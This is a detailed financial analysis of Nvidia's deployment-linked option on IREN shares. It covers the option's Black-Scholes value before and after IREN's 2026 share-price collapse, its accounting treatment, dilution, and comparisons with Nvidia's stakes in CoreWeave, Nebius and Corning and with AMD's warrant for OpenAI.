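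### What 600,000 GPUs would cost

IREN's disclosures allow a rough estimate of its cost per GPU. In March, IREN expected to spend about $3.5 billion in connection with its order for more than 50,000 B300s, or at most $70,000 per GPU. That includes servers, storage, networking and labour as well as the GPUs. For the Microsoft contract, *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports a prepayment of about $1.9 billion, which covers around a third of the capital cost. That implies a total of roughly $5.7 billion for 76,000 GPUs, or $75,000 each.

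At those prices, 600,000 GPUs would cost $42 billion to $45 billion, about twenty times the most Nvidia could pay IREN under the option. The 450,000 GPUs beyond the 2026 plan account for $32 billion to $34 billion of that. For comparison, in November IREN had about $15 billion of planned capital spending left for the year to June 2027, including buildings, and had not yet secured about $6 billion of it.

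The final cost would probably be higher, because the estimate covers the machines but not the buildings, substations and cooling. IREN already had about $6 billion of data-centre assets on its books in September. The estimate also uses prices from 2025 and early 2026. Lewis expects GPU systems to keep getting more expensive because memory and storage are scarce, and later generations may cost more per GPU even if they do far more work. If the remaining 450,000 GPUs cost $100,000 each, they alone would cost $45 billion. IREN would pay less if tenants' own Nvidia GPUs at its sites counted towards vesting.

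## What the option is worth

At IREN's closing share price on 7 May 2026, the standard formula for pricing options puts Nvidia's option at about $1.1 billion, assuming all of it vests. At the price on 20 November, the same formula gives about $100 million. Both figures are calculated from public share prices.

### Why an out-of-the-money option has value

On 7 May the option was out of the money by $13.15 a share. Its value came from the five years that Nvidia could wait before deciding whether to buy, because it would gain from a large rise in the shares but would not have to buy them after a fall.

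Suppose IREN's share price in five years has five equally likely values. The table compares a calm company with a volatile one that has the same average share price.

| | Possible share prices | Average price | Average gain from an option at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm company | $30, $40, $50, $65, $100 | $57 | $6 |
| Volatile company | $5, $15, $35, $70, $160 | $57 | $18 |

In both rows the option pays off in only one case out of five. The volatile company's option is worth three times as much because its best case is much better, while the option holder loses nothing extra if its bad cases are worse. More time has a similar effect because the share price can move further.

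### The Black-Scholes formula

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the usual formula for this in 1973. It replaces the five prices with a continuous range of them:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Value today of an option on one share |
| S | Share price today |
| K | Exercise price, here $70 |
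| T | Years until the option expires |
| r | Yearly interest rate on a safe loan, as a decimal |
| σ | Volatility: the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns, as a decimal |
| N(x) | Probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable is below x |
| ln, e | The natural logarithm and its base, about 2.718 |

The first half of the formula is the value today of the shares the holder may receive. The second half is the value today of the $70 a share the holder may pay for them. In that half, K × e^(−rT) is the amount that would grow to $70 by expiry if invested now, and N(d₂) is the probability that the holder pays the $70.

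That probability isn't a forecast, because the formula assumes that the share will earn only the safe interest rate on average. It can assume this even for a company like IREN because a bank that sold such an option could protect itself by holding N(d₁) shares for each option, bought partly with borrowed money, and adjusting the holding as the price moved. The cost of doing this depends on how much the price swings, and hardly at all on where it is heading. Investors who disagree about IREN's prospects should therefore agree on the option's value if they agree on the volatility.

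The formula prices an option that its holder can exercise only on the last day. Because IREN pays no dividends, the formula also works for an option that the holder can exercise earlier. Exercising early would mean paying the $70 sooner and giving up the protection against a later fall in the share price.

### The value on 7 May 2026

With a share price of $56.85, five years to run, 80% volatility and 4% interest:

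d₁ = [ln(56.85 ÷ 70) + (0.04 + 0.32) × 5] ÷ (0.8 × √5) = (−0.208 + 1.8) ÷ 1.789 ≈ 0.890

d₂ = 0.890 − 1.789 = −0.899

This gives N(d₁) ≈ 0.813 and N(d₂) ≈ 0.184, so

C ≈ 56.85 × 0.813 − 57.31 × 0.184 ≈ $35.67.

For 30 million shares that comes to $1.07 billion.

The option is worth 63% of the price of a share, even though its $70 exercise price is above the market price and the formula gives only an 18% chance that the shares will be above $70 at expiry. In those cases, the average share price at expiry is about $306. At that price, IREN would be worth more than $120 billion, based on the 394 million shares that Google's stock page listed in late summer. Most of the option's $1.1 billion value therefore comes from a small chance of a very large rise in the share price, which is also the hardest part of the calculation to check.

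The volatility matters most. At 80%, and ignoring any trend, the share price ends about two years in three somewhere between a bit less than half and a bit more than double its starting level. One way to test whether that suits IREN is its beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Google listed IREN's beta as 4.27, meaning that a 1% move in the market has tended to go with a move of more than 4% in IREN. The American market's long-run volatility is around 16%, so market swings alone would give IREN about 68%. Adding a moderate amount of risk specific to the company brings the total to 80%. (Betas this high are rough estimates.)

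A lower volatility could be justified over five years, because companies tend to become less volatile as they grow and sign long contracts. At 60% volatility, the option was worth $28.18 a share in May, or $845 million. The 4% interest rate is close to what five-year US government bonds have paid in recent years, and using 5% adds only about 50 cents a share.

### The share price since the deal

The $70 exercise price was ambitious in May but not unrealistic, because IREN's shares had peaked near $77 the previous November, according to FX Leaders' *Iren Q3 Earnings*.

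The Next Web reported that IREN's shares rose 9% in late trading on 7 May, while FX Leaders reported a rise of more than 20%, to above $70. Late trading is thin and prices move quickly, so both may be right about different moments. Most of the jump had gone by 12:35 the next day, when the shares were at $58.83, up 3.5% on the previous close, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

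That rise is weak evidence about the option. Giving away an option worth $1.07 billion should alone have lowered the share price by nearly $3. The price rose by about $2, which suggests that investors valued the rental contract and the partnership at more than the option's cost, if they thought about that cost at all. But they were also reacting to poor results. MarketBeat lists quarterly revenue of $144.8 million, against the $219.7 million analysts expected.

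| Date | Share price | Multiple needed to reach $70 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026, close | $56.85 | 1.2 |
| 8 May, midday | $58.83 | 1.2 |
| 19 May, close | $47.74 | 1.5 |
| 20 May, close | $52.71 | 1.3 |
| Late summer | About $41 | 1.7 |
| Early November | $21.64 | 3.2 |
| 20 November, 2:40pm | $12.14 | 5.8 |
| 24 November, midday | $12.46 | 5.6 |

Within two weeks of the deal, IREN's shares were 16% below their pre-deal price. They later recovered some of that loss, but as of late summer they had not passed their November 2025 peak of $76.87, which was still their 52-week high.

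IREN's shares lost almost 80% from the end of September to the end of November, according to the German report *IREN-Aktie* (2026).

Much of this was not specific to IREN. 24/7 Wall St.'s *IREN Drops 13.4% as a Sector-Wide Selloff Hits AI Infrastructure Stocks* (2026) found no company news behind the fall on 20 November. Two similar companies, Cipher Digital and Applied Digital, dropped 13.8% and 12.9% the same day, and Nvidia was down 8.8%. Neocloud shares rallied on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and gave up much of the gain a day later. Moadel (2026), in *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally*, attributed the reversal to profit-taking amid worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran. IREN's rivals CoreWeave and Nebius fell almost as much as IREN that day.

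The sector explains only part of IREN's fall. On 24 November Nebius was up 2% for the year and CoreWeave was down 42%, while IREN had halved in a single month. IREN also fell slightly more than the other two that day, despite having the least debt of the three. Moadel pointed to IREN's roughly $4 billion of net debt and the $6 billion of planned spending it had yet to finance.

IREN added to these doubts on 5 November, when it reported a quarterly net loss of $263 million and the delay to its Microsoft installations. Demand looked healthy, with contracted future revenue up 22% in three months to $20.3 billion, according to Quartr's *IREN Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). Daniel Roberts told investors that capital markets had "become more selective in the last few weeks", and that people now asked whether a contract could be "delivered, financed and run at a profit".

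The results can't explain the whole slide, because much of it came before them. A 50% fall in the month to 24 November implies a price of about $25 in late October, already some 40% below the late-summer level. Most likely, investors turned against AI infrastructure in general, and marked IREN down more than some others because it still had so much money to raise.

### The value on 20 November 2026

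If the option expires on 7 May 2031, it had about 4.46 years left on 20 November. Keeping the other inputs the same:

d₁ = [ln(12.14 ÷ 70) + 0.36 × 4.46] ÷ (0.8 × √4.46) = (−1.752 + 1.606) ÷ 1.689 ≈ −0.087

d₂ = −0.087 − 1.689 = −1.776

C ≈ 12.14 × 0.4655 − 58.56 × 0.0379 ≈ $3.43.

That is $103 million for 30 million shares. The $12.14 price is from mid-afternoon, but a $1 difference would change the total by only about $14 million.

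The option lost 90% of its value while the shares lost 79%. Almost all of the option's loss came from the fall in the share price. If the shares had stayed at $56.85, the passage of six months would have reduced the value of each option by less than $2.

To reach $70 by May 2031, the shares would have to rise to 5.8 times their current price, or about 48% a year. On the day of the deal, they needed to rise only a little over 4% a year. According to the formula, the chance that they will be at or above $70 at expiry is now just under 4%.

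| Volatility | 7 May, per share | 7 May, total | 20 November, per share | 20 November, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $28.18 | $845m | $1.52 | $46m |
| 80% | $35.67 | $1,070m | $3.43 | $103m |
| 100% | $41.81 | $1,254m | $5.45 | $164m |

Raising the assumed volatility from 60% to 100% increases the May value by about half but more than triples the November value, because the shares now need a very large rise to reach $70.

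The autumn also showed that a volatility of 80% can be far too low over short periods. At that volatility, an 80% fall in two months is a move of about five standard deviations, which should practically never happen. The formula's bell curve leaves out the sudden jumps and panics of real markets. The 100% row is therefore somewhat relevant to November, although volatility won't necessarily stay this high for four years after a collapse.

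### What the formula leaves out

*Vesting.* The totals above assume that all 30 million shares vest. At IREN's best pace so far, nearly two-thirds would, which reduces the totals to about $700 million for May and $67 million for November. Whether the shares vest before expiry matters more than when, because Nvidia would normally wait until near expiry to buy them.

*The link between GPUs and the share price.* Scaling down in this way probably takes off too much. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, IREN installs all 600,000 GPUs and its shares reach $130. In the other, it stops at 200,000 and they fall to $10. On average two-thirds of the option vests, and the average gain on a share is $30, which suggests a total of

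30 million × ⅔ × $30 = $600 million.

But Nvidia exercises only in the good future, where the whole option has vested and each share brings a gain of $60. The correct average is

½ × 30 million × $60 = $900 million.

If IREN's shares ever rise far above $70, it will probably be because the company has built a lot and found customers for it. In that case, the vesting condition would only slightly reduce the value of Nvidia's option.

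The link between deployment and the share price could be weaker than the example assumes. In the September quarter IREN more than doubled its computing load, and its shares then collapsed. A company can install a lot of GPUs and still disappoint its shareholders if it pays too much to borrow or charges too little to rent the GPUs out. The share price also affects deployment, since IREN raises less money for GPUs from each new share it sells at $12 than at $57.

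The formula assumes that the holder can trade freely, but Nvidia may face the six-month holding period for unregistered shares. At 80% volatility, insuring a $100 share against any fall over six months would cost about $21, compared with the $30 per share Nvidia would gain by exercising at that price. That is roughly the most the restriction could cost, and it would cost nothing if Nvidia wanted to keep the shares anyway. If Nvidia also can't sell the option, it could cash in early only by exercising it and losing the remaining time value.

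*Dilution.* Exercise dilutes Nvidia's own new shares along with everyone else's. The usual correction multiplies the formula's result by the old number of shares over the new one:

394 ÷ (394 + 30) ≈ 0.93.

That lowers the May value from $1.07 billion to about $1.0 billion. The November value needs no correction because investors had known about the option for six months, so the market price should already reflect it.

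Given these points, a May value of $0.5 billion to $1 billion is easier to defend than $1.1 billion. The low end assumes 60% volatility and two-thirds vesting. Similar reasoning gives roughly $30 million to $160 million for November. The top of the November range is less than a third of the bottom of the May range, so the fall in value doesn't depend on the details of the model.

### How the option affects IREN's accounts

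Neither the May nor the August results release gives the option's *fair value*, the price it would fetch between willing parties on a given date. That figure, with the volatility and vesting assumptions behind it, would normally appear in the notes to the full accounts. IREN filed its full accounts for the year to June 2026 on 27 August, in its annual report (Form 10-K).

Nvidia is IREN's customer, which affects the accounting. Under American revenue rules (Topic 606), a company that gives a customer something of value must usually treat it as a discount and subtract it from revenue. If a landlord charges $100 in rent and gives the tenant an option worth $10 for signing, the landlord's revenue is $90. If the customer supplies something separate in return at a fair price, the company records a purchase instead.

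Nvidia is both IREN's customer and its main chip supplier, so the option could be treated as a discount to a customer or as payment to a supplier. IREN could argue that the option paid for engineering help or better access to chips. But the companies have announced no firm commitment from Nvidia to provide either, and Davis Polk ties the option to the Childress rental contract. It looks more likely that at least a large part of the option will be treated as a customer discount.

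If IREN deducted the full $1.07 billion from the $3.4 billion contract, it would report about $466 million of revenue a year from Nvidia instead of $680 million. It would probably deduct only the value of the shares it expects to vest. If vesting is proportional, reaching the 378,000 GPUs that IREN's 2027 plan has room for would vest 63% of the option, and the deduction would fall to about $135 million a year. Nvidia would still pay the full rent in cash.

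The rules generally fix the value of an option given to a customer on the day it is granted, so the fall in IREN's share price would not reduce the deduction. IREN could subtract more each year than the whole option was worth in November 2026.

If IREN had to record the option as a liability instead, it would revalue the option every quarter and report a gain whenever its shares fell. The balance sheet in IREN's August release makes this unlikely. It has no line for such a liability at the end of June, and the two lines for "other liabilities" total only $62 million. The formula values a fully vested option at about $420 million even at $28.93, the lowest share price in the 52 weeks to late summer.

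IREN's published revenue doesn't yet show how the company accounts for the option, because the Nvidia service doesn't start until early 2027. ARR won't show it later either, because it excludes accounting adjustments. The Nvidia contract could still count for $0.7 billion of ARR while adding much less to reported revenue.

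## The option compared with a direct equity stake

Nvidia paid cash for its other large neocloud stakes of 2026, putting $2 billion into CoreWeave in January and $2 billion into Nebius in March. Neither IREN nor Nvidia has disclosed any such payment to IREN in May. If Nvidia had instead bought $2.1 billion of IREN shares at the closing price on 7 May, its stake of about 36.9 million shares would have lost nearly four-fifths of its value by late November.

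### Nvidia's gain or loss at different share prices

The table compares that imaginary purchase with the option, assuming that all of the option has vested and that Nvidia paid nothing for it.

| IREN share price | Nvidia's result from buying shares | Nvidia's result from the option | IREN's cash from selling shares | IREN's cash from the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | −$1.66bn | $0 | $2.1bn | $0 |
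| $57 | +$6m | $0 | $2.1bn | $0 |
| $70 | +$486m | $0 | $2.1bn | Probably $0 |
| $140 | +$3.07bn | +$2.1bn | $2.1bn | $2.1bn |

The direct stake does better than the option at every share price above $56.85. Below that price the option does better, because Nvidia can leave it unused. If Nvidia exercises the option in full, it pays the same $2.1 billion as it would for the direct stake but gets 30 million shares instead of 36.9 million. At $140, the missing 6.9 million shares are worth about $970 million and account for the whole difference in gains.

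This comparison leaves out the interest Nvidia could earn on the $2.1 billion while it holds the option, about $460 million over five years at 4% a year. With that interest included, buying the shares is better than holding the option only if IREN's stock ends the period above roughly $69.

Assuming full vesting overstates the option's value. If the option vests in proportion to the 40,000 or so GPUs in service at the end of September, Nvidia could exercise it for only 2 million shares. A sudden rise in IREN's share price to $140 would then earn Nvidia $140 million instead of $2.1 billion. An investor who had bought the 30 million shares outright would gain on all of them.

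In a sale at the market price, IREN would receive $2.1 billion of cash for $2.1 billion of shares. The option was worth perhaps $0.5 billion to $1 billion on the first day by the usual pricing formula, and Nvidia may have paid nothing for it. If so, IREN's shareholders needed to get something else of value in return, either from the $3.4 billion rental contract or from the wider partnership.

### Cash, votes and a falling share price

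A direct sale would have given IREN $2.1 billion immediately. In its May results, IREN reported $2.6 billion of cash at the end of April, so the sale would have raised its cash by about four-fifths. In March, IREN budgeted $70,000 per GPU, including servers and networking. At that price, $2.1 billion would pay for 30,000 GPUs.

The option lets Nvidia choose when to pay, and it has good reason to wait until close to expiry. By then IREN will already have paid for the GPUs that made the option vest. Nvidia could exercise in stages and help fund the later purchases, but IREN can't plan on that, and a cautious lender wouldn't count the money as committed.

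Nvidia is also most likely to exercise the option when IREN can most easily raise money elsewhere. At $140 a share, IREN could raise $2.1 billion by selling 15 million shares to other investors, but under the option it would have to issue 30 million shares for the same amount. At November's price of about $12, $2.1 billion would be very useful to IREN, but Nvidia would have no reason to pay $70 a share.

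If IREN had sold shares directly to Nvidia, Nvidia would have shared the loss when the share price fell in the autumn, and IREN would have kept the cash from the sale. With the option, the existing shareholders bore the whole loss, and they would also give up part of the gain if the price rose far enough.

A direct stake would normally have given Nvidia votes immediately, whereas an option carries none until its holder exercises it. Based on the 394 million shares listed in late summer, 36.9 million new shares would be about 8.6% of the enlarged total. Nvidia would also have had a direct interest in how cheaply IREN sold further shares.

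### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that the company sold Nvidia 22,935,780 Class A shares at $87.20 each on 23 January and received the $2 billion the same day. The filing mentions no vesting condition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pumps another $2 billion into CoreWeave* reports that the purchase raised Nvidia's holding of CoreWeave's Class A shares from a little over 6% to about 9%.

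Nvidia put that money at risk. CoreWeave's shares were down 42% for the year on 24 November. Nvidia didn't pay exactly the price at the start of the year, but its loss on the January purchase is probably well over half a billion dollars.

The Nebius deal takes the form of an option but is much closer to a share purchase. According to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), Nvidia paid about $2 billion on 11 March for a "pre-funded" warrant. The buyer of such a warrant pays almost the full share price upfront and a token amount on exercise. Nvidia can buy 21,065,936 Nebius shares for $0.0001 each, or about $2,100 in total. The warrant has no fixed expiry date, and its value rises and falls with the shares.

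Nvidia's price in the Nebius deal works out at about $94.94 a share, close to the market price before the announcement. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) quoted the shares at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, up 15%, which gave Nvidia a paper gain of roughly $335 million. Nvidia had agreed not to sell the warrant or the shares for six months without Nebius's consent. IREN and Nvidia have announced no such restriction on the IREN option.

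Nvidia's deals with CoreWeave and Nebius both came with partnerships much like IREN's. Each company aims to build more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 using Nvidia's systems. Since Nvidia paid cash up front in those deals, the 5-gigawatt partnership with IREN doesn't by itself explain why Nvidia took an option there.

The companies haven't explained the difference. IREN may not have wanted to sell shares at $56.85 when it had $2.6 billion in the bank and its shares had been near $77 six months earlier. Or Nvidia may have been unwilling to put cash into a company that still earned most of its revenue from Bitcoin. Both explanations are plausible, but the second would suggest that Nvidia had less confidence in IREN.

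### Corning

Nvidia's deal with the glass maker Corning, announced in the same week as IREN's, combined a stake paid for upfront with an ordinary option. According to Corning's filing, as reported in MT Newswires' *Nvidia Gets Warrant to Purchase Up to 15 Million Shares of Corning* (2026), Nvidia paid $500 million and received a pre-funded warrant for 3 million shares, plus an option to buy 15 million more at $180 each. Exercising that option in full would cost another $2.7 billion, bringing the total to the $3.2 billion reported in headlines.

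Most of the $500 million seems to have paid for the pre-funded shares. The Next Web (2026) put Corning's share price in the mid-$150s before the announcement. At $155, the 3 million shares were worth $465 million, leaving about $35 million for the option on the other 15 million, or a little over $2 a share. That is very little for a three-year option, which makes it more plausible that Nvidia paid little or nothing for its option on IREN.

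Corning's share price is uncertain, though. A second report, MT Newswires' *Corning to Expand Optical Connectivity Capacity Under Nvidia Deal* (2026), gives it as $204.42 on 6 May, up 4% on the day, which is hard to reconcile with the mid-$150s. If the higher figure is right, the option was already in the money, and the pre-funded shares alone were worth more than Nvidia paid in total.

Nvidia can exercise its Corning option at any time, with no deployment target. The option lasts three years, though Sherwood News reported that it may end sooner if the partnership does. Corning pledged to raise its American fibre production capacity by more than 50%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Inks $500 Million Deal for Shares in Fiber Maker Corning* (2026).

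### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

The closest match for IREN's vesting condition is in a warrant from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. On 5 October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares. As in IREN's deal, the shares vest as GPUs are bought and delivered. However, AMD granted the warrant to a customer, while IREN granted its option to its chip supplier.

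AMD set out the warrant's terms in its *Form 8-K* (2025). The first part vests after delivery of the first gigawatt of AMD's MI450 GPUs, which OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy. The whole warrant vests only if OpenAI and its partners buy 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600. The warrant expires on 5 October 2030.

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. At $600 a share, they would be worth $96 billion. Because the exercise price is so low, each vested share is worth nearly its full market value to OpenAI. Thirty million IREN shares on the same terms would be worth about $364 million at $12.14 a share, if they had vested. Nvidia's option has no exercise value at that share price because its exercise price is $70.

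Both deals reward the holder only if the share price is high. AMD makes a high price a condition of vesting, and IREN gets a similar effect from its option's $70 exercise price.

AMD published the text of its warrant for OpenAI with the filing, which gives some idea of what IREN's agreement could contain. OpenAI can choose a cashless exercise. With limited exceptions, it can transfer the warrant only to affiliates. Antitrust approval can come before an exercise or as part of it. OpenAI loses any unvested shares when the warrant expires, or if AMD ends the supply contract early because OpenAI has broken it.

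If IREN's agreement contains a similar link, the option would depend partly on the Childress rental contract. Such a link is plausible because AMD's warrant and Corning's option can both end when the business relationship ends, although AMD blacked out the detailed vesting schedule.

| Deal | Cash paid at the start | Shares | Price on exercise | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave sells to Nvidia, January 2026 | $2bn | 22.9m | None (bought outright) | None announced |
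| Nebius sells to Nvidia, March 2026 | About $2bn | 21.1m | $0.0001 | No deployment target announced |
| Corning sells to Nvidia, May 2026 | $500m in total | 3m and 15m | $0.0001 and $180 | No deployment target |
| IREN grants to Nvidia, May 2026 | None disclosed | Up to 30m | $70 | Full vesting at 600,000 GPUs |
| AMD grants to OpenAI, October 2025 | None disclosed | Up to 160m | $0.01 | Up to 6 GW of purchases and a $600 share price |

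These deals show that an upfront payment from Nvidia was possible and that chip companies use deployment as a vesting condition. They don't show which structure works best. CoreWeave and Nebius both took cash, and on 24 November one was down 42% for the year and the other up 2%. IREN differs from both in its size, Bitcoin history, need for money and deal with Nvidia. Comparing five contracts that differ in so many ways can't isolate the effect of any one term or reveal the undisclosed parts of IREN's agreement.

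### IREN's case for the option

Daniel Roberts told investors that the option ties Nvidia's money to IREN's success in building data centres and operating GPUs in them. The structure has advantages for IREN over a direct sale of shares.

The $70 exercise price was 23% above IREN's market price on 7 May, so Nvidia can't profit from a modest rise. A shareholder who bought at the market price that day would have made money at $60, even if IREN had built nothing. If Nvidia exercises in full, IREN will issue 30 million shares for $2.1 billion, instead of the 36.9 million it would have issued at the 7 May price.

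The vesting condition also benefits IREN's shareholders. Nvidia could exercise its Corning option immediately, but it can't exercise most of its IREN option until the GPUs are in place, so it gets less if the expansion stalls. BTW Media likewise said the structure ties Nvidia's capital to execution, though it noted that this also limits Nvidia's upfront exposure.

But IREN can deploy all 600,000 GPUs and still receive nothing from the option if its shares are at $60, because Nvidia would have no reason to pay $70. Good execution would probably help the share price, but so would lower interest rates or a rally in AI shares, which IREN doesn't control.

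### Control of the milestones

A reward for reaching a target works best when the recipient can influence the target. OpenAI, for example, can earn AMD shares by buying more GPUs. Nvidia has less influence at IREN, because IREN decides how many GPUs to order and builds the sites, and IREN's customers may decide when the machines are acceptable.

Nvidia has some influence because it makes the GPUs and decides who gets them when they are scarce. This could matter a great deal in 2027, when Roberts expects its next generation to be extremely scarce. Nvidia also certified the Horizon 1 cluster. If the contract counts a GPU only once it is in service, how quickly Nvidia accepts the machines it rents at Childress could also affect vesting.

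However, the option gives Nvidia little reason to use that influence in IREN's favour, because Nvidia gains so little per GPU. Even with IREN's shares at $140, sending it 10,000 scarce GPUs would earn Nvidia $35 million through the option, assuming proportional vesting, while the systems containing them sell for about $700 million. Nvidia would earn roughly the same from the chips whoever bought them, so the option might decide a close choice between customers but would hardly outweigh another customer's greater size or reliability.

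Nvidia's influence over the rest of IREN's business is also limited. The Next Web suggested that Nvidia takes stakes in neoclouds partly to keep capacity built on its chips "priced and serviced as Nvidia would prefer". The announced terms of the option don't give Nvidia a seat on IREN's board or any say over its prices.

AMD said it had issued its warrant "to further align strategic interests", which is much the same language IREN used. But AMD was paying its customer in shares, while IREN was paying its supplier. A company can describe almost any grant of shares as alignment, so the word is not much evidence of how a particular deal works.

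### Whether vesting works like a volume rebate

A volume rebate is a discount that grows as a customer buys more. A paint maker might refund a builder $1 a tin on orders above 1,000 tins. The builder then has a reason to keep buying from the same supplier.

AMD's warrant for OpenAI works in much the same way. AMD described it as an incentive for OpenAI to make "substantial purchases", and the two companies agreed to treat it for tax purposes as a "sales discount or allowance". If the warrant vests, OpenAI gets AMD's chips more cheaply because it also gets shares for far less than they are worth.

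The option affects IREN's chip purchases in the opposite way to a direct equity stake. IREN pays for its GPUs and, as it deploys them, also gives Nvidia the right to buy shares. With proportional vesting, each GPU comes with options on 50 shares. Those options were worth about $1,800 in May, which resembles a surcharge of about 2.5% on a $70,000 GPU. At November's share price, they are worth about $170, or about 0.25% of the GPU's price.

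The option also doesn't encourage IREN to stay loyal to Nvidia. A customer with a rebate loses it by switching suppliers, but IREN would lose nothing under the announced terms if it bought another maker's GPUs, and its shareholders would avoid some dilution. IREN may well have strong reasons to stay with Nvidia, such as what its customers ask for.

The comparison with a rebate makes more sense for Nvidia's $3.4 billion rental contract, where IREN is the seller and Nvidia the customer. But vesting doesn't depend on how much computing Nvidia rents, and GPUs that IREN installs for Microsoft seem to count just as much. The option is better understood as IREN's payment for winning Nvidia as a customer and partner, which grows as IREN installs more Nvidia GPUs for any customer.

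### The circular-financing argument

In circular financing, a supplier funds or rewards its customers, who then buy its products. A simple example is a tractor maker that lends farmers the money to buy its tractors. Its sales rise immediately, but if the harvest fails, it can lose both the loans and the next year's orders.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that many industries use this kind of vendor financing to some degree, but the scale of Nvidia's worried analysts. That week Nvidia had announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money for data centres. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio. If customers can buy chips only with their supplier's support, sales figures overstate the real demand, and trouble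 at one company can spread quickly to others.

Critics have applied this argument to neoclouds in particular. The Decoder, which mentioned IREN's option in its report, described a view that such deals in effect pay in advance for Nvidia's own GPUs. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) made a similar point, calling the CoreWeave investment the latest of the circular deals that had lifted AI valuations.

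CoreWeave disputed this. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would spend the $2 billion on research, staff and data-centre costs, not on Nvidia hardware, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave to Speed AI Data-Center Expansion*. That answers only part of the criticism, because using Nvidia's money for those costs can let CoreWeave spend more of its other money on chips.

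The argument is much weaker for IREN's option, because the option is not known to have brought IREN any money. Nvidia hasn't paid the $2.1 billion, so IREN can't have spent it on GPUs. If Nvidia exercises the option, IREN might well spend the proceeds on more Nvidia chips, and the description would then fit.

A headline about a $2.1 billion investment could make IREN look safer, raise its share price and help it borrow money for GPUs. Nvidia would then get some of the benefit of funding a customer without spending anything. This indirect version of the criticism is harder to dismiss. There is little sign of a lasting rise in the share price, which was 16% below its pre-deal level within two weeks, but it is more difficult to tell from outside whether Nvidia's name helped IREN with lenders.

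The criticism applies better to the rental contract, because Nvidia will be renting machines from IREN that contain Nvidia's own GPUs. But Nvidia gets computing for its own research, so the contract isn't simply a subsidy. It would look more like one if Nvidia had overpaid or left the machines idle, and nothing disclosed so far suggests either.

Totals of Nvidia's investments can blur the distinction between an option and a direct stake. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* includes IREN among more than $40 billion of commitments, of which $30 billion went to OpenAI. But Nvidia doesn't have to pay the $2.1 billion for IREN shares or the $2.7 billion for its larger Corning option.

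### What Nvidia would lose if IREN failed

The critics are right that Nvidia's direct loss on the option would be small. It would lose whatever it paid for the option, possibly nothing, and the chance of a later gain, which was worth about $100 million in November under the pricing formula if everything vests. With a direct stake, it could have lost the full $2.1 billion.

Nvidia would have more to lose from its other business with IREN. IREN might not deliver the computing that Nvidia has agreed to rent, and Nvidia would have to find a replacement. IREN would also stop ordering GPUs. Expanding from the 150,000 GPUs in its 2026 plan to 600,000 would mean spending at least $32 billion on machines, much of it on Nvidia's products. Other buyers might take those chips while supplies are short, but they might not in a general downturn, when IREN's creditors could also be selling used GPUs. These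 are ordinary risks of having a large customer, and Nvidia would face them without the option.

Nvidia has accepted much more risk with some other neoclouds. In a $6.3 billion deal that runs until April 2032, it agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave’s unused cloud capacity*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes a broader programme in which Nvidia guarantees neoclouds a minimum revenue on their GPUs and takes a share of what they earn above it.

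Under such a guarantee, Nvidia pays when demand is weak, which would help a neocloud that was struggling to find customers and pay its lenders. The option requires nothing of Nvidia in those conditions, so a guarantee would do much more for IREN in a downturn than an option at $70. Roberts said in May that IREN and Nvidia were discussing other forms of support.

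## What the option means for IREN's dilution and financing

If Nvidia exercised the whole option, it would own about 7% of IREN. At a share price of $100, the exercise would cost the other shareholders about 2% of their shares' value. Both effects are modest compared with IREN's other fundraising. The company raised $4.7 billion from new shares in the year to June 2026, more than twice the most Nvidia could pay under the option.

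### How many shares IREN has

IREN lost $263 million in the September quarter, or $0.66 a share, according to Jones (2026), in *IREN (NASDAQ:IREN) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.06 EPS*. That implies an average of about 398 million shares over the quarter, close to the 394 million that Google listed in late summer. Moadel (2026), in *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay*, puts the loss at $0.62 a share, which would imply 424 million shares. Because the first figure is closer to Google's count, 400 million is a reasonable round number.

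On that base, 30 million new shares would increase the total by 7.5%. Nvidia's stake would be

30 ÷ (400 + 30) ≈ 7.0%.

A shareholder who owned 1% of IREN before the exercise would own 0.93% afterwards.

IREN's share count rose by about 37 million in roughly three months, from the 357 million Google listed on 29 May. That increase is larger than the 30 million shares the option could create, although Google's figures may lag behind the actual issues by some weeks.

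A larger share count would shrink Nvidia's percentage stake and could keep it below 5%, the level at which investors generally have to disclose their holdings. If IREN had 400 million existing shares and Nvidia owned none of them, Nvidia would reach 5% when about 21 million of its option shares had vested. Under proportional vesting, that would take about 421,000 GPUs. If IREN had more than 570 million shares excluding Nvidia's, Nvidia could hold all 30 million option shares and stay below 5%.

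### What exercise would cost the other shareholders

A smaller percentage of the company is not the same as a loss of money, because Nvidia would pay for its shares. Suppose the option has fully vested, IREN trades at $100 and Nvidia pays the full $2.1 billion in cash. In millions, the value of each share becomes

(400 × $100 + $2,100) ÷ 430 ≈ $97.91.

The other shareholders lose 2.1% of their value, although their percentage of the company falls by 7%. At any share price *S* above $70, the fraction they lose is

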